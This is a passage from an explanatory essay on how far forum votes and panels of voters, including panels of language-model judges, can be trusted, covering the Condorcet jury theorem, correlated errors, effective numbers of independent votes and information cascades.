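Miller assumes that people vote sincerely. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) examines what happens when they vote strategically. In Odora's model, sometimes one option is better for everybody, and sometimes the better option depends on a voter's type. Nobody knows which situation they are in, but each voter has a little evidence. A single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. If the others have all voted on their evidence, a tie means that the evidence is evenly divided, which suggests that the question is one of taste. So each voter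 has a reason to ignore her evidence and vote by type, and in large electorates the model's voters do so. If the prior probability of a conflict of interest is at least one third, the majority doesn't reliably find the better option even when the same option is better for everybody. Forum members have less reason to vote strategically, since they don't have to live with the result, but a member who votes for whatever she would do herself is also voting by type.

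### What a crowd adds to a judgment of taste

The 60/40 example has only two kinds of people. Tastes usually differ by degrees, and a crowd with somewhat different tastes may still be informative. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018), in *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, modeled how much a person can gain by consulting others about what she herself will enjoy. In their model, the gain depends on how three things interact:

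- **Taste discrimination** is how sharply someone's liking distinguishes between options. A person who enjoys almost every film about equally loses little by following a bad recommendation, whereas a person who loves a few and hates the rest can lose a lot.
- **Crowd diversity** is how much the members of the crowd differ from one another.
- **Similarity** is how closely the crowd's preferences match those of the person deciding.

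A standard formula for averages, simpler than their model, shows why diversity and similarity both matter. Suppose that *k* people rate many options on the same scale, with equally spread-out ratings. Let *s* be the average correlation between their ratings and the asker's, and *c* the average correlation between two members of the crowd. The crowd's average rating then correlates with the asker's own ratings by

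$$r=\frac{s\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

If *s* and *c* are both 0.3, one adviser's ratings correlate with the asker's at 0.30, the average of ten advisers' ratings at 0.49, and the average of 101 at 0.54. Adding more advisers can't raise the correlation above 0.55. If the advisers are more alike, with *c* at 0.6, the average of 101 reaches only 0.39, because they share more of the same quirks. A larger crowd is more misleading for an asker whose tastes run against the crowd's. With *s* at −0.1 and *c* at 0.3, the correlation goes from −0.10 with one adviser to −0.18 with 101.

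IESE Insight's *Taste Test* describes two laboratory studies in which Müller-Trede and colleagues found support for their model. In one, 108 participants listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, participants watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the complete films, then watched and rated them a week later. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgments helped predict what a given participant would like. Crowds of about 10 to 15 people could be enough if they combined similarity and diversity well, which fits the way the gains level off in the formula.

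According to IESE Insight, almost any outside opinion helps with an unfamiliar subject, but people who know the subject well do better with advisers who share their tastes. People seem to have some sense of when similarity matters. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* reports four studies in which participants chose music from recommendations. Highly discriminating participants looked for an adviser with similar tastes rather than the majority opinion, and less discriminating participants did so less.

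These results give the woman a reason to listen to people unlike herself, but her situation differs from the studies in two ways. The participants had heard the same music or seen the same clips as the person whose taste they were helping to predict, while none of the forum members has worked in her office. She is also making one large choice, and the studies measured accuracy over a series of small ones, where a few bad predictions do little harm.

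### Reports from people who have made the choice

A vote for "leave" is usually a prediction or a recommendation. A report from someone who left a similar job is a different kind of evidence, and it can be surprisingly useful, even from a stranger.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested this in a 2009 paper, which Bownds (2009) quotes at length in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the experiment. The researchers sent each of 33 female students on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men and asked her beforehand to predict how much she would enjoy it. Some women saw the man's photograph and profile before predicting, while others saw only another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale that Time gives as 1 to 100. After predicting, each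 woman saw the other kind of information, so they all had the same information before the date. The women who predicted from another woman's rating made errors about half as large as those who predicted from the photograph and profile.

In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly be used to classify their personality. Half read descriptions of the three possible types and predicted how each result would make them feel. The others learned only how one earlier student had felt on receiving the worst type. Everyone then received the worst type. Those who knew the earlier student's reaction had predicted their own feelings with 63 percent less error.

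Even after the method had worked, 75 percent of participants in the dating experiment thought the profile and photograph would have given them the better prediction. The experiment was small. The paper's abstract lists only 25 forecasters, presumably because the first woman to date each man had no earlier rating to see. The stakes were also lower than in a career move, since a bad date is much easier to recover from.

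Gilbert and his colleagues say that another person's report beats one's own imagination when people react alike and imagination is poor, and does worse when the opposite is true. They think reactions are more alike than most people suppose, since people everywhere prefer warmth to cold and winning to losing. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert predicts that if two randomly chosen people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 percent.

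That may be true of all experiences, but people ask a forum about choices that look close, not about whether they would rather be warm or cold. People are most likely to differ on these choices, so they can largely agree about life in general and still split 60/40 on whether to leave a particular job.

Most forum votes also aren't reports of experience. A member who has never left such a job has to imagine it, which is the method that did worse in Gilbert's experiments. People also tend to err in the same direction when they imagine. According to the excerpts in Bownds, they overestimate how unhappy they would be after missing a promotion or becoming disabled, and how happy they would be after winning a prize. Walsh and Ayton (2009) discuss one explanation from research on illness, which is that people fail to foresee how much they will adapt. Exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced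 the error. If most voters imagine that a new job will stay as exciting as its first month, their competence could fall below one half for any asker who would get used to it.

### Ratings and reasons

A tally works like a set of ratings, but forum members also write down their reasons. *Word-of-mouth and the forecasting of consumption enjoyment* (He and Bond, 2013) tested whether ratings or written reviews better help people predict what they will enjoy. In the first experiment, 23 students tasted jellybeans, rated them on a 100-point scale and wrote short reviews. Another 118 students read some of this material and predicted how much they would like each flavor. About three weeks later, they tasted the jellybeans. Opinions varied widely on cinnamon and less on vanilla. The table shows the average prediction error in points.

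| What the students had read | Cinnamon | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Average of all ratings | 28.8 | 15.8 |
| One person's review | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| One person's rating and review | 12.4 | 23.1 |

Averaging the ratings seemed to help with vanilla and did almost nothing for cinnamon. With cinnamon, one stranger's review led to a smaller error than the average of all the ratings, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An experiment with 165 students and three music clips showed a similar pattern. When the reviewer's taste was far from the reader's, predictions from a rating were off by 32 points and predictions from a review by 19. When their tastes were close, the errors were 9 points with a rating and 15 with a review.

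He and Bond's explanation is that a reader can check a reason against her own preferences. If a reviewer praises an apartment building for its pool, a reader who doesn't swim can discount the praise, which she couldn't do with a five-star rating alone. Likewise, the woman can discount "leave, you'll never get promoted there" if she doesn't want a promotion. On a question where people's interests differ, she may learn more from five comments with reasons than from the whole tally. She shouldn't rely on feeling sure, though, because in the jellybean experiment the students' confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy.

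### The whole crowd or a few similar people

If similarity matters so much, an asker might do better to ignore the crowd and follow the few members most like her. In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) examined when this works, using 14,000 people's ratings of 100 jokes. They divided the people into communities of 250 and simulated each person using the others' ratings to predict which of two jokes she would find funnier. She could find similar people by comparing ratings on 5 to 75 jokes that she and the others had already rated, and the predictions were about 25 other jokes.

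People's tastes in jokes had little in common, with an average correlation of 0.11 between two people. Copying one random person gave the right prediction about 54 percent of the time. Following the crowd's average was right more than 70 percent of the time for people with mainstream tastes, but it did worse than chance for people whose tastes ran against the average.

Following the most similar people became worthwhile only as the number of shared jokes grew. With five shared jokes, the best method for more than four fifths of people was to average either everyone or everyone whose taste seemed at least slightly similar. Following the ten most similar people did better than averaging everyone after about 15 shared jokes, and with 75, the broad averages were still best for only about 10 percent of people. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best method, because someone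 who agrees with you about a few jokes may do so by luck.

Nobody shares fifteen job changes with the woman, so she can't find her closest matches from a record of past choices. Judging by the evidence from the jokes, guessing at them from two or three shared opinions may do more harm than good. Analytis and colleagues would advise an inexperienced person to go with the mainstream. That is sensible if her tastes are ordinary, but it is the worst method for someone with unusual tastes, and with little experience of such choices she may not know which kind she has. They suggest that clues such as age or profession could help to judge similarity when shared experience is lacking, but their simulation didn't test this.

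### Shared errors and intergroup bias

A crowd can also go wrong when the right answer is the same for everybody. Miller took 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates and scored the most popular answer to each question as if it came from one extra student. The average student got 62 percent right and this imaginary student got 87 percent, beating the average on every test. But some questions had a wrong option that attracted a large share of the class. When Miller reused those questions in later semesters, the new students tended to choose the same wrong options, so a bigger class would not have helped.

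On r/AmItheAsshole, whether voters identify with the asker may be one source of this kind of error. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, studied 126,716 comments by 18,111 people on 36,163 posts from 2018 to 2022, using only posts whose writers had stated their gender and age. They took the commenters' gender and age from the commenters' own posts. They counted NAH with NTA, because both clear the asker, and ESH with YTA. Their statistical model allowed for the commenter's and the asker's own gender and age, the post's topic, length and score, and differences between individual posts and commenters.

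Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear an asker of their own gender (95 percent confidence interval 2.5 to 3.8). Closeness in age had a smaller effect. The chance of clearing the asker rose by 1.0 percentage point (0.5 to 1.6) each time the ratio between the commenter's and asker's ages narrowed by a factor of 1.5, for instance from 30 and 20 to equal ages. The effect was stronger among younger commenters and was no longer statistically significant for commenters aged 38.

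A result from Hou and colleagues suggests that these differences reflect bias rather than better understanding, such as a woman may have of what another woman is going through. In 20,464 posts that also gave the gender and age of the other person in the conflict, voters who shared the asker's gender were 5.4 points (4.1 to 6.8) more likely to clear her when the other person was of a different gender from hers. When the other person was of the same gender as the asker, the estimate was −0.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Better understanding of the asker should help her in both kinds of conflict, whereas taking sides by gender would help her mainly in the first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the study is observational and shared experience may matter more in conflicts between men and women.

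Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 causal analysis by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, which found that the forum's judgments are not biased by gender. Both findings could be right, because an analysis of how male and female askers fare overall can miss an effect that depends on who is judging. They could still conflict, though, because women wrote 81 percent of the comments in Hou's data. Women wrote 82 percent of the comments on women's posts, while men wrote only 20 percent of those on men's posts. By itself, the average effect of 3.2 points would therefore make the share of clearing votes about 2 points higher for women's posts than for men's, although other differences in how the forum treats them could offset this.

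A difference of two percentage points between pools of voters hardly matters when 70 percent agree, but it can decide a close case. Suppose 49 percent of one pool would clear the asker and 51 percent of another would. With 401 independent votes, the chance that a majority clears her is 34 percent in the first pool and 66 percent in the second. With 4,001 votes, the chances are 10 and 90 percent, so a shared leaning matters more as votes accumulate.

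### Signs that voters are competent

Nobody can tell from a vote how competent the voter is, but an asker or a developer can look for signs of competence. For voters who answer from their own case, the earlier formula separates whether they know what suits them from whether the same thing would suit the asker.

**Experience of the choice** affects whether voters know what suits them. Suppose a voter has a 0.7 chance of being like the asker. If she has left a similar job and has a 0.9 chance of being right about how it suited her, her competence for the asker is 0.66. If she is only imagining leaving and has a 0.65 chance of being right, her competence is 0.56. Recent experience is better because people also misremember their past feelings, according to National Geographic. The woman should look for people who stayed as well as people who left. Those who left mostly did so because they expected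 to be happier elsewhere, so their reports may be rosier than hers would be.

Feedback on past advice matters for voters who try to judge what suits other people. Scheibehenne (2010) cites earlier research in which even small amounts of feedback improved people's predictions of someone else's preferences. A career counselor who hears from clients a year later gets such feedback, but forum members seldom do. A short record is weak evidence of skill. Someone who advised by tossing a coin would be right in at least 7 out of 10 cases about 17 percent of the time, and in at least 15 out of 20 only about 2 percent of the time. The record should also come from people with varied interests, because an adviser who always says "leave" will look good if most of her clients wanted to go.

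**Similarity to the asker** is best judged on the facts the choice depends on. For the woman's job, those are probably savings, dependents, trade and appetite for risk, more than age or gender. She can improve her chances of getting useful votes by including these facts in her post and asking people how their situation compares. A developer could ask annotators whether they have faced the choice, what they did and how it turned out, then record the answers alongside their votes to help decide how much weight each vote gets.

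On a question of blame, however, a voter's similarity to the asker can make the vote weaker evidence. A voter who resembles the asker may understand her better, but the results from r/AmItheAsshole suggest that the voter may also side with her. If the woman had asked whether she was wrong to shout at her manager, she would need to hear from some managers too.

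## Estimating how many independent opinions the vote contains

Voters who resemble the asker and have faced the same choice can still all make the same mistake. All 101 forum members read one post about the woman's job. If she left out that her manager retires next month, none of them could take it into account, and more voters would repeat the mistake. Condorcet's theorem rules out such shared mistakes by assuming that voters are independent.

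Votes may not be independent even if nobody has seen anyone else's. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, call it a tempting mistake to assume that they are. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't remove common causes, which affect many votes at once. Voters may share evidence, such as a witness report, or concepts and methods that shape how they think. They may also share conditions such as noise or heat, which affect how well people judge but have no bearing on the question.

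On a forum, the shared evidence is the post, and the shared ways of thinking include a country's attitudes to work and the forum's stock advice. If members have often read "never quit without another job lined up", a hundred of them repeating it may add little to hearing it from one. News of widespread layoffs could make everyone who reads the post that week more cautious, even if the woman's own trade is hiring.

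Common causes usually make voters right or wrong together. If one member is right about the woman's job, her post probably gave a fair picture of it, so other members are more likely to be right too. This is true even before a visible score has influenced anyone.

### The effective number of votes

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *ρ* be the average correlation between the scores of two voters, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If *n* voters each have competence *p*, the variance of the share of right votes is

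$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share right})=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For independent votes, the term in brackets is 1. To find how many independent votes would vary as much as the actual ones, divide *n* by that term:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This is the effective number of votes. For 101 votes and a correlation of 0.1, it is 101/11, or about 9. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers need it because people from the same household or neighborhood tend to give similar answers.

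| Average correlation | 101 votes | 10,001 votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The equivalent number of independent votes can't exceed 1/*ρ*, so if the correlation stays at 0.1, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent votes. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two people, reduces 101 votes to the equivalent of about 50 independent ones.

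### When the account may mislead

The effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right.

Suppose an asker's account of their job is fair with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 if the account is fair and 0.2 if it is misleading. For a given kind of account, the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Their average competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as in the earlier calculations for the woman's job.

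| Voters | Majority right, if votes are independent | Majority right, if all read one account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | 0.80 |

With 101 voters, the majority is almost always right when the account is fair and almost always wrong when it misleads. Because accounts are fair about 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about that often. Adding voters removes the errors individuals make independently, and hardly any of those remain with 101 voters.

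The correlation in this example is the variance of competence between accounts, 0.04, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24. The result is 1/6, which gives the 101 votes an effective number of 5.7. A majority vote among five independent voters with a competence of 0.6 would be right 68 percent of the time, and among seven, 71 percent. This crowd is right more often than either, so its effective number is smaller than the size of an equally accurate jury of such voters.

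The same average competence and the same correlation can also go with very different results:

| How competence varies between accounts | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|
| 0.67 for 90% of accounts, 0 for 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.7 for 80% of accounts, 0.2 for 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 for 50% of accounts, 0.4 for 50% | 0.51 |

Kaniovski (2008) explains why in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Three voters can produce eight patterns of right and wrong votes. Their competences, their pairwise correlations and the requirement that probabilities add to 1 give only seven equations for the eight pattern probabilities, so one quantity remains free. With 101 voters there are more than 10³⁰ patterns and 5,152 equations. Kaniovski determines the remaining quantities in two ways, and each gives a different theorem. In one, positive correlation makes a competent majority less reliable,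 and in the other it has no effect.

Even so, a low enough correlation guarantees a good result. In 1992, Krishna Ladha proved a version of the jury theorem for correlated votes. As Kaniovski summarizes it, both of Condorcet's conclusions survive if the average correlation stays below a certain bound. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about how far a random quantity can stray from its mean, gives a bound of this kind. It implies that the majority is at least as reliable as a single voter whenever

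$$n_{\text{eff}}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{p}{p-\tfrac12}\right)^{2}$$

At a competence of 0.6, the effective number must be at least 36. For 101 voters, that means an average correlation of at most 0.018. At a competence of 0.7, a correlation of 0.07 is low enough. A crowd that falls below the bound may still do well. In the example with one account, the effective number is below 6, yet the majority beats a single voter by 20 points. But we can't assume this will happen without knowing more about how the votes depend on one another.

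### Why the two premises are hard to justify together

A defender of the 98 percent figure might argue that forum members are right more often than not, since most posts aren't misleading. The defender could add that their votes are independent once we take the post as given, since members voted separately and the post was the main thing they shared. Both of Condorcet's premises would then hold.

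Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, calls this kind of argument tempting but sloppy because it uses two different probabilities. The competence claim is about a post picked at random from many, while the independence claim is about one particular post.

| What the probability covers | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Many posts about jobs | Plausible: 0.6 on average | Fails, because some posts mislead nearly everyone |
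| This post only | Either 0.7 or 0.2, and nobody knows which | Plausible, once all common causes are held fixed |

Independence fails in the top row. If we learn that 99 of the first 100 voters were wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the next voter is probably wrong too.

In the bottom row, the woman can't tell whether the voters are competent on her post. She can see that the post makes most readers favor leaving, but it misleads them only if leaving is the wrong answer, and she doesn't know whether it is. Dietrich thinks finding out whether voters are competent on a particular problem may be even harder than solving it.

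The woman is unsure about both her account and the voters, so the top row describes her position better. She may have noticed only the bad days at work, or written the post after one of them. Dietrich concludes that an observer like her need not be nearly certain that a majority is right, even a very large one.

Separate votes can also add very little once the shared evidence is held fixed. If all the evidence is in the post and every reader is perfectly rational, their votes can differ only because of what they believed beforehand. A split of 61 to 40 shows that forum members do bring something of their own. Some of that is useful, such as experience of a similar firm, but some of it may be irrelevant, such as tiredness.

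The premises can all be true at once in special cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider doctors who each run a separate test on one patient, with no shared influences, so that more doctors bring more evidence. The equivalent for the woman would be 101 people who had each watched her at work on a different day. Forum members can't offer that kind of evidence, although a few former colleagues could come close.

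### Larger crowds can improve without becoming infallible

Dietrich and Spiekermann still expect larger groups to be more reliable, but they treat the near-infallibility of very large groups as an artifact of assuming that voters are competent whatever the evidence is.

Their own theorem still assumes that votes are independent for each particular problem, but it requires only that voters have a tendency to competence. This means that, for any amount *ε*, a competence of ½ + *ε* must be at least as probable as one of ½ − *ε*. Some problems can be misleading, as long as problems that are easy to the same degree are at least as common. Under these premises, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches the probability that the shared facts point toward the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

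In the example with one account, that limit is 0.8. The example doesn't strictly satisfy the condition, since a competence of 0.2 occurs and a competence of 0.8 never does, but larger crowds do better there anyway. The condition can matter a good deal in other cases, however. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.9 on 70 percent of posts and 0.4 on the other 30 percent:

| Voters | Majority right |
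|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 11 | 77% |
| 101 | 71% |

Here, a panel of five does best, and a crowd of 101 does worse than one person. A few voters are enough to get the easy posts right. On the slightly misleading posts, a small panel is often right by luck, but a large crowd almost never is.

It is uncertain whether forum votes show a tendency to competence. In a court, the other side can challenge a misleading account, but on r/AmItheAsshole most voters read only the asker's account, and she has reasons to make herself look good. Misleading accounts may therefore be more common there than in the cases jury theorems usually describe.

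Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion can improve the vote even though it gives voters more evidence in common, because it can make them more competent. If a member asks the woman whether she has requested a transfer, and her reply corrects a false impression, every later voter benefits. If the chance of a fair account rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the majority's reliability would rise to about 0.9, which no number of extra voters could achieve.

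### Crowds whose correlations fade as they grow

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large crowd of correlated voters still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between their errors shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows, each voter's expected vote points to the right answer, and individual votes are not too erratic. The result covers simple majority, plurality rule, and many other voting rules.

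The condition on covariance allows strong correlations between some voters, as long as most pairs have little or none. Suppose each voter's errors correlate at 0.3 with those of ten friends and not at all with anyone else's. The average correlation then falls as the crowd grows, because the ten friends are a smaller share of it.

| Voters | Effective number if each correlates at 0.3 with ten others | Effective number if every pair correlates at 0.1 |
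|---|---|---|
| 101 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 1,001 | 250 | 9.9 |
| 10,001 | 2,500 | 10.0 |

Pivato shows that many social networks fit the middle column. If only directly connected people have correlated errors, a network fits when the average number of connections per person grows more slowly than the population. This can be true even if a few people are extremely well connected.

A forum vote on one post belongs in the right-hand column. Every voter has read the same account, so each new voter's errors correlate with everyone else's. In the example, the covariance between any two voters is 0.04 whether 101 people vote or a million. Recruiting voters from other forums might weaken the effect of stock advice, but the new voters would still be relying only on the woman's post.

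The forum doesn't meet the condition of Pivato's theorem, so this isn't a flaw in the theorem. Pivato also doubts that modern democracies always meet it. Most voters get their information from a few independent sources, and they choose to associate with people who already agree with them. Forum members do the same when they join a community because they like its attitude to work or relationships.

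Adding accounts would help more than adding voters. Suppose five of the woman's coworkers each describe the job to a separate large group of readers, and each account is fair with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If all the votes are pooled, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each group's majority verdict instead counts as one vote, the majority of those five votes is right about 94 percent of the time. Pivato credits Guillermo Owen with arguing in 1986 that an indirect vote like this can beat a direct one when voters within each group are correlated.

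A developer who collects votes on many posts is better placed than the woman, because a misleading account of one job need not affect the votes on another. With a correlation of 1/6 within each post, 101 votes on each of 100 posts have a combined effective number of about 570. The same 10,100 votes, spread as five votes on each of 2,020 posts, have an effective number of about 6,060. But these figures account only for errors that differ from post to post. If askers regularly leave out their own faults, or if the forum always recommends leaving, spreading the votes won't remove the error because it recurs on every post.

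### Panels of language models

Some developers use language models in place of human annotators. They ask several models which reply is better, or whether an answer is correct, and take the majority verdict. If each model has its own quirks, the vote might cancel them out.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. In most of the tests, the models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the effective number of judges was 2.18. In a test on pairs of replies, which is closer to the comparisons used for reward models, the effective number was 1.99.

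*SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three small models that judged whether answers were correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions. The table compares each panel with its best member.

| Test | Models | Panel accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main set of sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, pairs of replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
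| *SLMJury*, best panel | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the legal questions, at least one model was right 98.4 percent of the time, but the majority often chose a wrong answer. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

Models' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators had disagreed, then simulated judges who had the same error rates in each group but voted independently. On the main set, the simulated panel was right about 94 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the real one. Difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the gap, or 13.5 percent with finer groups. It may explain more, because the questions people disagree on aren't always the ones that are hard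 for models.

Choosing models from different companies helped little, because errors were only slightly more similar between models from the same company. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made the panel slightly less independent. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using an established statistical method to estimate their error rates, closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. Newer models have since replaced several of those on the panel, and their errors may be correlated differently.

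A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, to check labels for online shopping. Their effective number was only about 2.6, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Adding a new family of models helped much more than adding a new prompt. Even in Kohli's main test, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, which was right only about 67.5 percent of the time. A developer without known answers can't tell which judge is best, but can use a panel to avoid relying on a single bad one.

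People may be more independent than models. For groups of ten simulated from the human labels, Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. However, the comparison favors humans because the answer key is the majority view of human annotators. If most people share a misconception about an item, the key treats it as correct, and the calculation leaves out their shared error. Testing forum members against the forum's own verdicts would have the same weakness.

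### Estimating the correlation

To measure the correlation between errors, a developer needs questions whose answers are known independently of the voters. If the same judges answer every question, the developer can follow Kohli's method and record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each right answer, then calculate the correlation between each pair of judges. The average of these correlations goes into the formula for the effective number.

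On a forum, different people usually vote on different questions, so a pair of voters may have only one or two questions in common. The developer can then look at how much the share of right votes varies between questions. Rearranging the variance formula gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{p(1-p)}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{share right})}$$

Suppose 101 members vote on each of 200 questions, and 60 percent of all votes are right. If the votes were independent, the share of right votes would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across questions. If the standard deviation is instead 20.5 points, the effective number of independent votes is (0.6 × 0.4)/0.205², or about 5.7, as in the example with one account.

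Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items. A small test can miss a rare but serious common cause. If one account in twenty misled nearly every voter, a 20-question test would contain no such account 36 percent of the time, and the voters would look more independent than they are.

The test questions also have to resemble the ones the developer cares about. Questions about overtime law have answers the developer can look up, but voters can read the statute themselves, while they know the woman's office only from her description. A low correlation on legal questions would therefore be weak evidence about errors that come from one-sided accounts. A better test would use past askers whose employers or coworkers had also described the job, so that the developer could see what the posts left out.

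### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared error

The votes alone are not enough to estimate the correlation between voters' errors, because people can also agree when they are all right. Working without an answer key would otherwise be much easier. Pivato points out that perfectly reliable voters would always vote alike, although their errors would have no covariance. Their agreement would look the same as that of voters who had all fallen for the same misleading account.

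*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* argues that a user can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items in the main set and wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If the judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

Votes on many questions can give some indication of whether the voters depend on one another or on a shared influence. If panels split less often than independent voters would, after allowing for differences in question difficulty and voter ability, something is probably making the votes agree. But this doesn't show whether it is moving them toward the truth.

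The woman has only one vote to look at. Suppose she knows that her account is fair with probability 0.8, and that voters have a competence of 0.7 if it is fair and 0.3 if it misleads. In either case, about 70 percent of them will choose the same option. The majority is right with probability 0.8 whether the result is 71 to 30 for leaving or 710 to 300. Condorcet's formula, with a competence of 0.7, would make the majority practically certain to be right in both cases.

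A larger majority can even be less likely to be right. In the original example, voters have a competence of 0.2 when the account misleads, so on average 80 percent of them choose the wrong answer, whereas 70 percent of well-informed voters choose the right one. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, a vote of 61 to 40 would make it almost certain that the account was fair and the majority right. After a vote of 81 to 20, the probability that the majority was right would be only 0.21.

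Nobody asking a forum for advice knows these figures. To find out whether her post gave a fair picture, the woman needs information that didn't come from the post. One coworker who reads it and tells her what she left out could be more useful than another thousand votes.

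## Finding out whether voters saw the tally

A misleading post can give people the wrong idea even if each of them votes alone. On most forums they can also see how others have voted, so early votes can influence later ones, an effect researchers call herding.

A reader who sees that "leave" already has 40 upvotes may take the score as evidence that leaving is right, or may just want to agree. Forums also tend to put high-scoring comments at the top, where more people read and can vote for them, so an early lead can grow even if readers ignore the score.

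### How an information cascade starts

People can copy each other even if they are all rational and want to be right. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simple model, which also applies to the woman's job. Suppose forum members vote one at a time, and each sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. Both answers are equally likely at first. Each member has some private evidence, such as experience of a similar firm, that points to the right answer with probability 0.6, independently of everyone else's. A member who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

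1. Ann votes first. Her evidence favors leaving, so she votes "leave", and everyone can infer what her evidence was.
2. Bob votes "leave" if his evidence agrees with Ann's. If it favors staying, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he votes "leave".
3. Carol's evidence favors staying. She knows that Ann's evidence favored leaving and that Bob's probably did too.
4. Dan and everyone after him have to decide what to make of three votes for "leave".

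Carol can work out the odds. After Ann's vote, Bob would vote "leave" with probability 0.8 if leaving is right (0.6 plus half of 0.4), and with probability 0.7 if it is wrong (0.4 plus half of 0.6). Combining Ann's vote, Bob's vote and Carol's own evidence, in that order, gives odds in favor of leaving of

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.8}{0.7}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=\frac{8}{7}$$

This is a probability of about 0.53, so Carol should vote "leave" against her own evidence. She would also have voted "leave" if her evidence had favored it, so Dan learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people do best to make the same choice regardless of their own evidence.

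If Ann and Bob vote differently, their votes cancel out and Carol starts afresh. But the first two votes start a cascade 76 percent of the time, and the chance that ten people vote without starting one is less than 1 in 1,000. If each member's evidence is right with probability *p*, the probability that the cascade settles on the right answer is

$$P(\text{correct cascade})=\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

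For *p* = 0.6, this probability is 0.63, whereas the majority of 101 independent voters would be right with probability 0.98. Nearly all the votes are copies, so their effective number is close to 1. It is still reasonable for Carol and the others to copy, because a late voter is right 63 percent of the time by following the cascade and would be right only 60 percent of the time by relying on her own evidence. The asker loses, because she learns nothing from the later votes about what the voters knew.

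The order of voting can decide the result. If the first two members have evidence for leaving and the next two have evidence for staying, everyone votes "leave", but if the same four people vote in the opposite order, everyone votes "stay". A first voter known for having slightly better evidence can start a cascade alone, as a self-described career counselor might on a forum.

The woman's result of 61 to 40 doesn't look like a pure cascade, which would have produced a nearly unanimous vote. Forum members can also share evidence in comments, and in the model a large crowd that could see everyone's evidence would almost certainly find the right answer. This requires independent evidence, though, and members who know only what is in her post have little to add. In more general settings, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect milder effects, with people's choices becoming similar and the group learning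 slowly. They also note that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. A comment from one well-informed coworker could end one.

### Experiments with random first votes

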